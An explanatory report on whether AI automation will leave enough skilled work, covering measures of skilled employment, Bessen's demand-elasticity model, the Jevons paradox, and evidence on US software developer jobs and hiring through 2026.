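# Will there be enough skilled work for most people as AI automates software and knowledge jobs?

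## What would count as enough skilled work?

Skilled work is work that needs long training or experience, such as auditing accounts, designing a bridge or rewiring a house. It usually pays better than other work, and many people spend years in education hoping to get it. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. They began doing some skilled work in the early 2020s, and now do much of the coding and routine analysis that companies used to employ skilled staff to do. Economists disagree about how much skilled work this will leave for people.

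The disagreement is largely about what happens after a machine takes over part of a job. Customers may buy far more of a product once it is cheaper, or only slightly more. People may keep some of the work, but those whose tasks are automated may or may not be able to move into it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), an assessment from the scientific bodies that advise the US government, treats a net loss of jobs as a lesser worry than the possibility that cheap machine substitutes could erode the value of workers' skills. If that is right, a country could keep nearly everyone in work and still run short of skilled work, so the definition of "enough" matters a good deal.

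### Measuring skilled work

Training raises pay when it gives workers expertise that is both scarce and necessary for something valuable. The National Academies illustrate this with two jobs that consist of preventing collisions. In 2021 the median American air traffic controller earned $131,000 and the median crossing guard $31,500. A crossing guard could not fill in for a controller, though most controllers could presumably work at a school crossing in an emergency.

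National surveys cannot measure expertise directly, so statisticians instead use a worker's occupation, the schooling the job normally requires, or the schooling the worker has. These measures give quite different estimates of how much skilled work there is. The figures below are for the United States, and the shares do not carry over to other countries, which define occupations and qualifications differently.

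Occupation is the broadest proxy for skilled work. In October 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's agency for labour data, classified 44.9 percent of employed people as working in "management, professional, and related occupations". Managers and specialists in business and finance made up 19.5 percent of all workers, and professionals such as engineers, teachers and nurses made up 25.5 percent. In 2025, according to the bureau, these occupations employed 26.3 percent of workers aged 20 to 24 but 48.8 percent of those aged 35 to 54.

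Counting jobs by the schooling they require gives a much lower figure. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics assign each occupation one typical path of entry. Registered nursing, for example, counts as a bachelor's-degree occupation, although some nurses enter with a two-year associate's degree or a diploma (*Measures of education and training*). Using this method, the bureau's *Occupations that Need More Education for Entry are Projected to Grow Faster* (2025) counts 50.8 million jobs that typically needed at least a bachelor's degree in 2024, or 30 percent of the 170.0 million total. The gap between 30 and 44.9 percent exists partly because many managers rose through experience and never needed a degree.

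Job advertisements give an even lower figure. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that 19.3 percent of US jobs advertised on Indeed in November 2025 required at least a bachelor's degree. But high-turnover jobs make up a larger share of advertisements than of employment, because employers have to refill them more often.

The last proxy for skilled work is the worker's own education. In the first quarter of 2026, 65.2 million of the 142.8 million employed people aged 25 and over were graduates, or 45.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This share has risen for decades. The Bureau's *Higher share of employed women than men held a bachelor's degree* (2026) shows it rising from 30.1 percent of employed women and 31.6 percent of employed men in 2000 to 49.6 and 41.7 percent in 2025. But it measures the supply of educated people, and a worker with a degree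 may hold a job that isn't skilled.

In 2024 the country had on average about 63.6 million employed graduates aged 25 and over, compared with the 50.8 million degree-level jobs. Even if graduates had filled all of those jobs, nearly 13 million would have been working in jobs that don't normally require a degree, which economists call underemployment. The 13 million is a rough figure, because the two counts come from different surveys and one person can hold two jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists individual choice and the general rise in schooling among the reasons why workers' education can exceed what their occupations require, so a graduate's underemployment is not by itself evidence of harm from AI.

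Knowledge work, a related term, is skilled or clerical work whose output is information, such as code, analysis, text or decisions. It only partly overlaps with skilled work, since a surgeon's output is a repaired body and a data-entry clerk needs fairly little training. Office and administrative support, much of it clerical knowledge work, employed another 9.9 percent of American workers in October 2026. Programming gets much of the attention in debates about AI, but the National Academies counted software developers as slightly less than 1 percent of the US workforce in 2022, so their experience matters to other workers mainly as an early case.

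Degree-level jobs do not employ most Americans on any of these counts, and they never have. In 1940, under 5 percent of the population had a college degree, according to the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. But a count based on degrees leaves out skilled trades workers such as electricians and plumbers, who learn through long apprenticeships. Adding everyone in construction, extraction, installation, maintenance and repair to the managers and professionals brings the total for October 2026 to 52.4 percent, though that includes building labourers whose jobs need little training.

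Skilled work for most people is a higher bar than full employment, which means that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. The United States has reached full employment several times, but even then most people did not have degree-level work. Under the stricter definitions of skilled work, AI would have to leave more skilled jobs than have ever existed for most people to have one. A more useful test is whether the share of people in skilled work stays at its present level or rises, and whether people who have trained for skilled work can get it.

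### Three standards of "enough"

The least strict standard is that people have a job of any kind. A stricter one is that the job uses their training. An even stricter one also requires the job to pay at least as much as such work paid before, adjusted for inflation. People who disagree about whether there will be "enough" work often have different standards in mind, so they can disagree even when they accept the same facts.

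By the modest standard, rich countries were doing well when they entered the period of generative AI. The National Academies report that at the end of 2022 average employment and participation rates across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were the highest on record, although the records go back only to the 2000s. In the United States, unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), in which one economist describes the country as at or very near full employment. But the rate fell because people left the labour market, and someone who has stopped looking for work does not count as unemployed. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year.

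Hourly wages rose 3 percent over twelve months in which prices rose 3.7 percent, so an average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier. The month could reassure a reader who wants a job for everyone, but not one who wants pay to keep up with prices. Because these figures are averages across the whole economy, they cannot show whether people were working in the jobs they had trained for, or whether AI affected the result.

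The labour share often comes up in this debate and is easy to confuse with pay. It is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest goes mostly to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, of which workers receive $60. If AI raises the total to $150 and workers then receive $75, their pay has risen by a quarter while the labour share has fallen from 60 to 50 percent. A falling labour share means that workers' income has grown by a smaller percentage than owners' income. It does not by itself show that workers are poorer or have lost skilled jobs.

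### How a shortage can appear without mass unemployment

Suppose a city has 100 trained financial analysts who earn $50 an hour, and employers want exactly 100 at that wage. AI then takes over part of the analysts' work, and labour demand (how much work employers want to buy at each wage) falls. Employers now want only 80 analysts at $50 an hour and would hire all 100 only at $40. Whether demand would actually fall depends on how strongly customers respond to cheaper analysis (price elasticity) and how close they are to having nearly all they want (satiation).

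If wages adjust freely, pay drops by a fifth, to $40, and all 100 analysts keep their jobs. Nobody is unemployed or underemployed, so counting analysts would not reveal the loss, which is entirely in pay.

If employers instead hold pay at $50, perhaps because of contracts or fear that cuts would drive away their best people, they keep 80 analysts. The other 20 take jobs in shops and warehouses at $20 an hour. Unemployment is again zero once they have moved, but a fifth of the city's analysts are underemployed. Nationally, such a move can mean a large pay cut. In 2024, median pay was $92,260 in occupations that typically need a bachelor's degree and $47,150 in those that need a high school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

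Employers can also go from 100 analysts to 80 in four years without dismissing anyone, if five retire or leave each year and nobody replaces them. The people who lose out are then 20 younger people who trained as analysts and can't find a vacancy. Mass unemployment would follow only if the displaced found no other work or refused what they found. Employers in this example want less analysis at the old wage, which can happen even if the amount of work in the economy isn't fixed. Economists call the mistaken belief that it is fixed the lump-of-labour fallacy.

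Real markets mix these outcomes, though London's taxi drivers came close to a pure pay cut. They spend years memorising the city's streets, and phone apps with satellite navigation gave the same knowledge to anyone with a car. The National Academies note that London has as many cabbies as ever, but that their earnings dropped by about 10 percent when Uber arrived. The cabbies' work still used their training.

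Headlines blur the distinction between slower hiring and more layoffs. Employment changes by the number of people hired minus the number who quit, retire or lose their jobs. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes both stalled hiring and job cuts, but the 6,000 is a net figure. It could result from a surge in layoffs, or from an ordinary month of departures in which employers hired slightly fewer people than usual.

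Layoffs hit people who already have jobs, and quickly raise unemployment benefit claims and the unemployment rate. A fall in hiring mainly hurts people trying to find work, especially new graduates, and workers who want to change employer. Some of these people search for longer and count as unemployed. Others settle for a job below their training or stay in education, so the unemployment rate doesn't include them. An absence of mass layoffs is therefore weak evidence that demand for skilled work is holding up.

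### Tasks, jobs and AI exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks, sometimes dozens. AI usually takes over some of those tasks before it takes over all of them, so its first effect is often to change what the job involves. Office computers changed secretaries' jobs in this way. According to the National Academies, secretaries used to answer phones, take shorthand, file papers and type. Clerical workers now do little of that apart from the typing, and increasingly handle work such as expense accounts and event planning. Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task that workers used to do, and augmentation when it helps them do the task better or do something they could not do before. The same tool can automate some of a worker's tasks and augment others.

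To compare occupations, researchers calculate AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or already appears to be doing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which accompanies its job projections for 2025 to 2035, combines five such scores. Three are theoretical, including two that estimate whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The remaining two scores are based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. The agency ranks every occupation on each score, takes one median rank for the theoretical scores and another for the usage-based scores, and sorts the 831 occupations into groups from "low" to "very high". TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations fall in the highest group, including web developers and customer service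 representatives.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against treating such a list as a list of jobs that will disappear. The categories are relative, so some occupations would rank at the top even if AI could do very little. They also don't distinguish between AI doing workers' tasks for them and AI helping workers do those tasks. The theoretical scores are also based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, which is a serious limitation by late 2026 because models have improved enormously since then.

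All five scores also treat the tasks in a job as independent of one another, which they often are not. Many jobs contain a bottleneck task that AI cannot yet do and without which the rest of the output is worth little. If AI drafts a building's plans in minutes but an engineer must still inspect the site before anyone can build, the engineer's time may become more valuable. An exposure score would show only that AI can now do most of the engineer's tasks.

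Earlier predictions of this kind have gone badly wrong. In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation, and gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation a probability of at least 97 percent each. The National Academies found that employment in these services grew by 19 percent over the next seven years, and that it doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024, while accounting software became widespread. The probabilities were estimates of what a computer could do, but employment also depended on how much accounting customers would buy. Today's AI can do far more of an accountant's work than that software could, so employment may not grow again.

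## When AI makes a product cheaper to produce, do the people who make it lose work?

If AI lets an accountant finish twice as many tax returns in a week, a firm needs half as many accountants for the same number of returns. But cheaper returns may attract customers who used to do their own taxes, and then the firm may need all of its accountants or even more. Price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Demand is elastic when the figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

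In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Boston University economist James Bessen used a simple model of demand elasticity to explain why some American industries added workers for decades as they automated, then cut jobs as automation continued.

### From productivity to jobs

The model describes a single industry, such as weaving. Its output, q, equals what one hour of work produces, A, times the number of hours worked, L:

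q = A × L

If a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth an hour, 1,000 hours of work produce 10,000 yards. A better loom raises output per hour, which economists call labour productivity.

Bessen then assumes that rival producers undercut one another until the price of cloth, p, only just covers the cost of making it. Wages are the only cost in the model, so the price equals the hourly wage, w, divided by hourly output:

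p = w/A

At $20 an hour and 10 yards an hour, a yard costs $2. If productivity doubles, it costs $1.

Customers buy a quantity D(p) that depends on the price, and the industry makes what they buy. Setting A × L equal to D(p) and dividing by A gives the hours of work that the industry needs:

L = D(p)/A

Higher productivity reduces the hours needed to make each yard, but it also lowers the price, which increases demand. A one percent rise in productivity lowers the price by one percent and changes employment by (elasticity − 1) percent. At an elasticity of 2, customers buy 2 percent more. Existing staff can produce half of that increase in their usual hours, so employment rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only half a percent more, so employment falls by half a percent.

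Looking at what customers spend gives the same answer. Since wages make up the whole price of cloth, all the money spent on it goes to weavers. At a fixed wage, the industry therefore employs more people when total spending on cloth rises and fewer when it falls. A price cut raises total spending, and so employment, only if demand is elastic.

In Bessen's model, whether employment rises or falls depends only on the elasticity of demand, not on the speed of technical change. If demand is elastic, faster automation creates jobs faster. But demand becomes less elastic as the price falls and customers get nearly all they want, and faster automation brings that point sooner.

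### Why demand becomes less elastic

Bessen's explanation for this goes back to Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value some uses of a good much more than others. When stone gets cheaper, people who already build with stone save money, and others start using it to replace brick or pave roads. Bessen applies the same idea to cloth, which was so expensive in the early nineteenth century that the average adult had one set of clothing. As the price fell, people bought a great many second and third sets. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts led them to buy little more.

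Suppose households could use 10 million yards of cloth a year, and the value of these uses ranges evenly from nothing to $10 a yard. Households buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. At $8 a yard, they buy 2 million yards and spend $16 million. At $5, they buy 5 million yards and spend $25 million. At $2, they buy 8 million yards but spend only $16 million. If weavers earn $20 an hour and wages are the whole price, the industry needs 800,000 hours of work at $8 a yard, 1.25 million at $5, and 800,000 again at $2. The elasticity of demand at these prices is 4, 1, and 0.25.

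Employment in this example rises and then falls as automation lowers the price, and this result doesn't depend on an even spread of values. Bessen proves that for several common distributions, including the bell curve, demand is elastic above a threshold price and inelastic below it. Automation adds jobs in an industry while the price is above the threshold and cuts them once it falls below. If the price is already below the threshold when a new technology arrives, the losses start at once.

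### Two centuries of cloth, steel and cars

Bessen tested the model on three American industries, using records of how much each produced per hour and how much of its product Americans bought per person.

| Product | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end | Yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% |
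| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% |

At the start of each series, a 1 percent price cut raised purchases by 2 to 7 percent, but by the end it raised them by less than 0.2 percent.

In the nineteenth century, demand for cloth grew faster than automation reduced the labour needed to make it. In an article for the IMF (2015), Bessen reports that power looms removed 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth over the century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour, output must have risen more than fiftyfold. For cotton textiles as a whole, output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies roughly three times as much work. Some of that growth came from a larger population. Bessen notes in *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* that the historian Robert Zevin attributed the early boom mostly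 to the settlement of the American West. Even so, Zevin's own guess at the early elasticity of demand, about 2.5, is close to Bessen's figure.

Employment in textiles and steel later collapsed. According to Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, the number of production workers fell between 1950 and 2011 from 350,000 to 16,000 in mills making cotton and synthetic cloth, and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steelmaking. Foreign competition could have caused some of these losses, so Bessen calculated how many jobs would have gone if productivity and demand had been the only influences. These two factors account for 71 percent of the losses in textiles and 80 percent in steel. From 1995 to 2011, however, they explain only about a third of the textile losses. Most of the rest followed the collapse of American clothing manufacture, which had been the mills' customer. Employment in car manufacturing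 rose and fell in the same way, but peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles.

In textiles and steel, productivity grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling, so faster productivity growth does not explain the job losses. Rising incomes probably played a part, because people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer, but this cannot explain why Americans bought so much more cloth as they grew richer in the nineteenth century. Income per person also rose only thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while the inflation-adjusted price of cotton cloth fell to about a thousandth of its old level. Bessen concludes that price often mattered far more than income.

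The history is good evidence that the same industry can gain jobs from automation and later lose them to it. The elasticities are much less certain, and Bessen calls them "very rough". The model fits the records closely, but for only three industries, and Bessen acknowledges that they were leading industries precisely because they grew so fast. An industry chosen at random might never have had such elastic demand, so these cases don't show that automation usually creates jobs at first.

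Office computers are a closer parallel to AI than looms are. Bessen compared 227 industries between 1984 and 2007. He expected computers to do more for employment in services than in manufacturing, where demand was closer to being fully met. Outside manufacturing, an average level of computer use was associated with job growth about one percentage point a year faster. In manufacturing, it was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year. But when Bessen allowed for lasting differences between industries, computer use was associated with slower job growth in both groups. Manufacturing still did worse, as he expected, but the results are weak evidence that computers added jobs in services.

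### When AI halves the hours

Suppose AI halves the hours of work needed to make a product. If wages make up the whole price, the price halves too. If the price elasticity of demand is constant, purchases then grow by a factor of 2^elasticity. Since each unit takes half the work, the number of jobs is multiplied by 0.5^(1 − elasticity). Jobs would roughly double at cotton's 1810 elasticity and roughly halve at its 1995 elasticity.

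The price of most products covers more than wages. Suppose a product sells for $100, of which $60 covers wages and $40 covers other costs, such as rent and equipment. Halving the hours of work saves $30, so the price falls only to $70. The company must still double its sales to keep all its workers, and a 30 percent price cut will do that only if the elasticity of demand is at least about 1.9.

| Elasticity | Jobs left of every 100 if wages are the whole price | Jobs left of every 100 if wages are 60% of the price |
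|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 85 |
| 1.94 | 192 | 100 |
| 2.13 | 219 | 107 |

Employment can therefore fall even when demand is elastic in the textbook sense. If output per worker doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, employment grows by 41 percent when wages make up the whole price but shrinks by 15 percent when they make up 60 percent of it.

If the AI itself costs $10 per unit, the price falls only to $80, and the elasticity needed to save the jobs rises to about 3.1. If the company faces little competition and keeps the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and half the jobs are lost, however elastic demand is. Later rounds of automation also lower the price less. A second halving of the hours saves only $15, and even if the work cost nothing, the price would still be $40.

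Bessen's simpler assumption, that prices fall in proportion to productivity gains, fit the historical cases well. It held almost perfectly in cotton for over a century, and in steel until 1974, when energy and materials became more expensive. Costs other than labor must also have fallen over those long periods. A law firm that adopts AI this year will probably pay the same rent as before, so the 60 percent case is likely to be the better guide to the first few years.

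The table may still overstate how much elastic demand protects jobs, because it holds elasticity constant while the price falls by up to half. In Bessen's account, elasticity would fall along with the price. On the other hand, the table leaves out improvements in the product. AI can make a service faster or better suited to the customer, and people may then buy more of it at any given price.

Halving the hours doubles output per hour, a far larger gain than most studies had found by the start of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a usual range of 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces, though AI has improved a great deal since those studies. A smaller gain threatens fewer jobs, but the elasticity of demand needed to keep every worker isn't much lower. If output per hour rises by 25 percent and wages are 60 percent of the price, the price falls by 12 percent, and keeping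 every worker requires an elasticity of about 1.7.

### The Jevons paradox

Optimists about AI and jobs often cite the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would make Britain burn more of it, because cheaper steam power would allow industry to expand. He called the opposite view "wholly a confusion of ideas", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). The paradox is the elastic case of Bessen's model, with coal in place of labour. Each unit of steam power needs less coal, but customers want so much more steam power that total coal use rises.

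Greater efficiency doesn't always increase total consumption. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, economists returned to Jevons and developed a more cautious version of his idea, called the rebound effect (Michigan Public, 2025). If a new car uses half as much fuel per mile and its owner drives 20 percent more, the extra driving cancels some of the saving, but the owner still burns 40 percent less fuel. Consumption rises only when the extra use outweighs the whole saving.

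Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argues that legal, consulting and financial services are already following the pattern of coal, whose use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Fortune (2026) reported his argument in April but objected that this pattern, known as the Jevons paradox, needs a cheaper input to unlock demand that did not exist before. Steam engines opened up new uses for coal, but it's not obvious that cheaper contracts will create new demand for lawyers' work. Some people and small companies surely go without legal advice because of its price, but Slok's comparison cannot show how many.

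Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument at a press briefing in May, also reported by Fortune (2026). If AI automates 90 percent of a job, he said, people will do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. For all of them to keep their jobs, customers would have to buy about ten times as much. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. In Bessen's model, faster change alone would not turn job growth into job losses, but workers would have less time to change occupation where demand is inelastic.

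A more basic problem is that the paradox is about how much of a resource people use, and AI is a resource too. The price of a token, the small unit of text by which AI companies charge, has fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. Spending on language models has still doubled since late 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in June. This looks like Jevons's coal, since buyers responded to cheaper computing by using much more of it. But it isn't evidence about jobs. If clients order ten times as many contracts and AI drafts all the extra ones, the use of computing rises but lawyers work no more hours.

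For the Jevons paradox to create jobs, each extra unit of output must still need a good deal of human work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says that customers must respond strongly to price and employers must find it hard to replace workers with the technology. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the paradox to AI that checks and grades work, warns against treating the paradox as a law. Organisations may have little need for more checking, or the cost of reviewing the AI's verdicts may outweigh the saving.

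### Where the model stops applying

Bessen's equations describe technology that makes workers more productive. If AI can do a whole job without help, extra sales create no extra work for the people who used to make the product. Complete replacement has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. Bessen expected automation to stay mostly partial for another ten or twenty years because the AI of the late 2010s failed badly at many tasks people could do. That reason is much weaker in late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

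Whether workers lose their jobs also depends on how many tasks the job involves. The economist Alex Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that an employer who automates one task out of twenty still needs a person for the other nineteen. Automating the only task left eliminates the position and its whole salary, so employers have far more reason to invest in it. Workers in a job with many tasks could become steadily more productive for years, then lose the job soon after AI can do the last few tasks.

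The model also covers only one industry at a time. Car makers hired rapidly in the 1910s partly because cars were replacing horse-drawn vehicles. American production of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Bessen's estimates for the car industry include the jobs that elastic demand for cars created in car making, but not the jobs it eliminated in carriage making. Job losses in an industry with inelastic demand can also be offset in other industries, when customers spend what they save on other things. Whether that creates enough skilled work depends on demand across the whole economy.

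Even within one industry, the model counts all workers together, whether or not their jobs are skilled. Weavers kept some valuable skills, such as coordinating the work of several looms, but an industry could also grow by hiring people with less training. The model also assumes a fixed wage, so it leaves out losses that come as lower pay. Bessen thinks the real difficulty is moving workers between industries, since new jobs may need different skills or be in a different place.

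Bessen limited the analysis to the next ten or twenty years. Demand for financial and health services might be elastic now, but if AI cuts their cost quickly, that demand could be satisfied much sooner than demand for cloth was. The history of cotton doesn't show how elastic demand is today, so researchers have to measure how customers respond to prices in each market. For software, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether demand will grow faster than costs fall. Bessen examined the same question in 2026 using data on software developers.

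## Has demand for software kept pace with AI-assisted programmers?

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than most workers. When Anthropic first published data on what people ask Claude to do, in February 2025, computer and mathematical occupations accounted for over a third of the queries. These occupations employ only 3.4 percent of American workers, according to *AI and Coder Employment*, by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026). By October 2026 AI agents took part in one in three pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). If customers already had nearly all the software they wanted, companies should by now need fewer developers.

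Demand for software in the United States appears to have kept pace with AI-assisted programmers. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Software output per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, but total software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year. Bessen's explanation is that demand for software is still elastic, and that AI also helps developers create new products that people want.

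### How many developers there are

The rise of 400,000 is probably too high. Bessen's count is close to that of the government's household survey, which asks people what job they do. The survey's 2025 figures, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, show 2.33 million developers in the labour force, of whom 76,000 were unemployed. An average of about 2.25 million therefore had jobs, so a count of 2.5 million in February 2026 would mean a jump of about 250,000 within months.

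Some of that jump is probably noise, because the survey reaches fairly few developers each month. The statisticians also update the survey's population estimates every January without revising earlier months, which Crane and Soto say creates a break in the series.

The employer survey counts fewer developers than the household survey, partly because it leaves out the self-employed. It counted 1.5 million in May 2022 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022*, 2023) and 1.69 million in May 2025 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The May 2025 estimate uses employers' replies from as far back as November 2022, so a recent downturn would show up late.

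| Occupation and survey | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers, household survey | about 2.1 million (November) | 2.25 million (average) |
| Software developers, employer survey | 1.5 million (May) | 1.69 million (May) |
| Full-time computer programmers, household survey | 422,000 (average) | 352,000 (average) |

Both surveys show the number of developers growing by about a tenth in three years. The computer scientist Lemire (2026) adds in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021 and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. In 2025 their unemployment rate was 3.3 percent, above the 2.6 percent for all professionals but below the 4.3 percent for all workers.

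The picture for later in 2026 is less clear. Employment in tech occupations, a group that includes many people besides developers, fell by about 26,000 in July, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade report on American data. But unemployment among these workers edged down to 2.8 percent, and one month of a noisy survey can't show whether the trend has changed.

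### Programmers and developers

News reports about disappearing programmers often concern "computer programmers", an occupation that government statisticians count separately from "software developers". Fortune (2025) says that developers design custom solutions and liaise between programmers and engineers. It reported that programmer employment had fallen to its lowest level since 1980, about half its early-2000s peak of over 700,000. Total US employment grew by nearly 75 percent between 1980 and 2025.

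Most of this decline happened before ChatGPT. *Employed full time*, a data series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows that the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022. It then fell to 325,000 in 2024 and rose to 352,000 in 2025.

The line between programmers and developers is blurry. About 381,000 people in the 2025 household survey worked as programmers, but employers reported only 92,230, probably because they list many of the others as developers. Crane and Soto note that the Labor Department's list of developers' tasks consists mostly of things like designing software and meeting clients, yet developers who describe their own duties report a good deal of hands-on coding.

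Between 2022 and 2025, the number of full-time programmers fell by 70,000, while the number of developers in the household survey rose by roughly 150,000. Together, the two occupations grew by only about 3 percent over those three years. Some of the new developers may therefore be programmers whose job title changed.

Crane and Soto found something similar for a wider group of "coders", which also includes database administrators, web developers and others who program a lot. Employment in this group grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about one percent afterwards. Growth fell from 6.1 percent a year to roughly zero in industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, and from 3.9 to 1.9 percent in other industries. Demand has kept pace with productivity so far, but by a much smaller margin than Bessen's count suggests.

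### What the output figures measure

Bessen calculates software output by adjusting customers' spending on software for price changes. If spending rises by 5 percent while prices fall by 4 percent, output has grown by about 9 percent. Software prices are hard to measure because a new version of a program is rarely the same product as the old one. If statisticians overstate the fall in prices, the calculation will overstate growth in both output and output per developer.

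Bessen's figures are also not quite consistent. The number of developers grew from 2.1 million in November 2022 to 2.5 million in February 2026, or about 5.5 percent a year. If each developer also produced 6.0 percent more every year, total output would have grown by about 12 percent a year, well above Bessen's 9.3 percent. Using the 2025 average of 2.25 million developers instead gives about 8.5 percent, which is closer to 9.3 percent and is another reason to doubt the February count. Bessen gives no dates for the 9.3 percent. If it is an average since 2003, it is weak evidence about growth since ChatGPT's release.

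Bessen points out that output has grown faster than output per developer, and concludes that demand for software is increasing. But this happens whenever the number of developers grows, because output per developer is output divided by that number. The comparison confirms that customers bought more software, but Bessen's model also requires that they did so because software got cheaper, which the comparison can't show. They may have bought more because they were richer or because smartphones and cloud computing gave them new uses for it.

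Much of the extra code that AI produces never becomes software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* tracked over 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and at the last step toward shipping software the gain was only 30 percent, presumably because people still had to decide what to build, then review and test it.

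The gain in finished software matters most for jobs, so to keep everyone employed, customers need to take about 30 percent more software rather than nearly three times as much. An agent that also handled review and testing could quickly raise the 30 percent figure.

### Openings and hires

Hiring figures are more recent than employment figures, and weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), a newsletter report from November, uses one dataset on job openings at over 9,000 tech companies worldwide and another on the careers of 124 million professionals. Openings for engineers grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent in the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. American companies have hired fewer software engineers every year since the 2022 peak, down from 239,000 that year to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026.

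Hiring can halve while the number of developers grows, because most moves between employers count as hires but add nobody to the occupation. Suppose there are 1,000 developers. In a boom year, 200 of them change employer, 80 newcomers find a first job and 30 people leave the occupation. Companies make 280 hires, and the number of developers rises by 50. In a quieter year, only 80 change employer, 50 newcomers arrive and 20 people leave. Hires drop by more than half, to 130, but the number of developers still rises by 30.

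Even so, Rachitsky's hiring figure and Bessen's headcount are hard to reconcile. Companies could not have added 250,000 developers between mid-2025 and February 2026 with only 113,000 hires in a whole year. New titles for existing staff and growth in self-employment could explain part of the gap. But either the career data miss many hires or the February headcount is too high, which the other figures also support.

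Engineering openings have risen by 44 percent since January 2024, while hires have fallen by 17 percent. Rachitsky infers that companies find it harder to land great engineers. That is possible, because jobs that take longer to fill stay in the count of openings longer. If both datasets covered the same employers, these figures would mean that the average opening stays up about 70 percent longer than before. Companies may be searching for rarer skills, or advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill. But the data on openings is global and the data on hires covers only the United States, so part of the difference may come from changes in other countries.

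Indeed Hiring Lab found that US software job postings rose by almost 15 percent between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7 percent. Software's share of postings also rose in most of the large economies it examined, but not in Germany or France.

The rebound started from a low level. Software postings had dropped by more than half in 2022 and 2023, and in mid-2026 they were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs had returned to about theirs. Senior jobs accounted for 71 percent of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, so the recovery offers little to people trying to enter the occupation. The recovery may also be fading, since by August the head of research at the trade association CompTIA said growth in new tech postings was levelling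 off, according to CBINEWS.

Rachitsky's data cover openings only at tech companies, while Indeed also lists jobs at banks, hospitals and manufacturers. Demand for developers may be spreading from the software industry to the companies that use software, which would fit Crane and Soto's finding that coder employment kept growing outside the most coder-heavy industries.

### The argument that demand for software is finite

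Several people who work in software accept that AI will lead to much more software but doubt that making it will take more developers. Schmidt, who coaches chief technology officers, argues in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026) that many companies run short of good ideas before they run short of developers. Schmidt says that AI has removed the "typing bottleneck" and that knowledge of what is worth building is now scarce.

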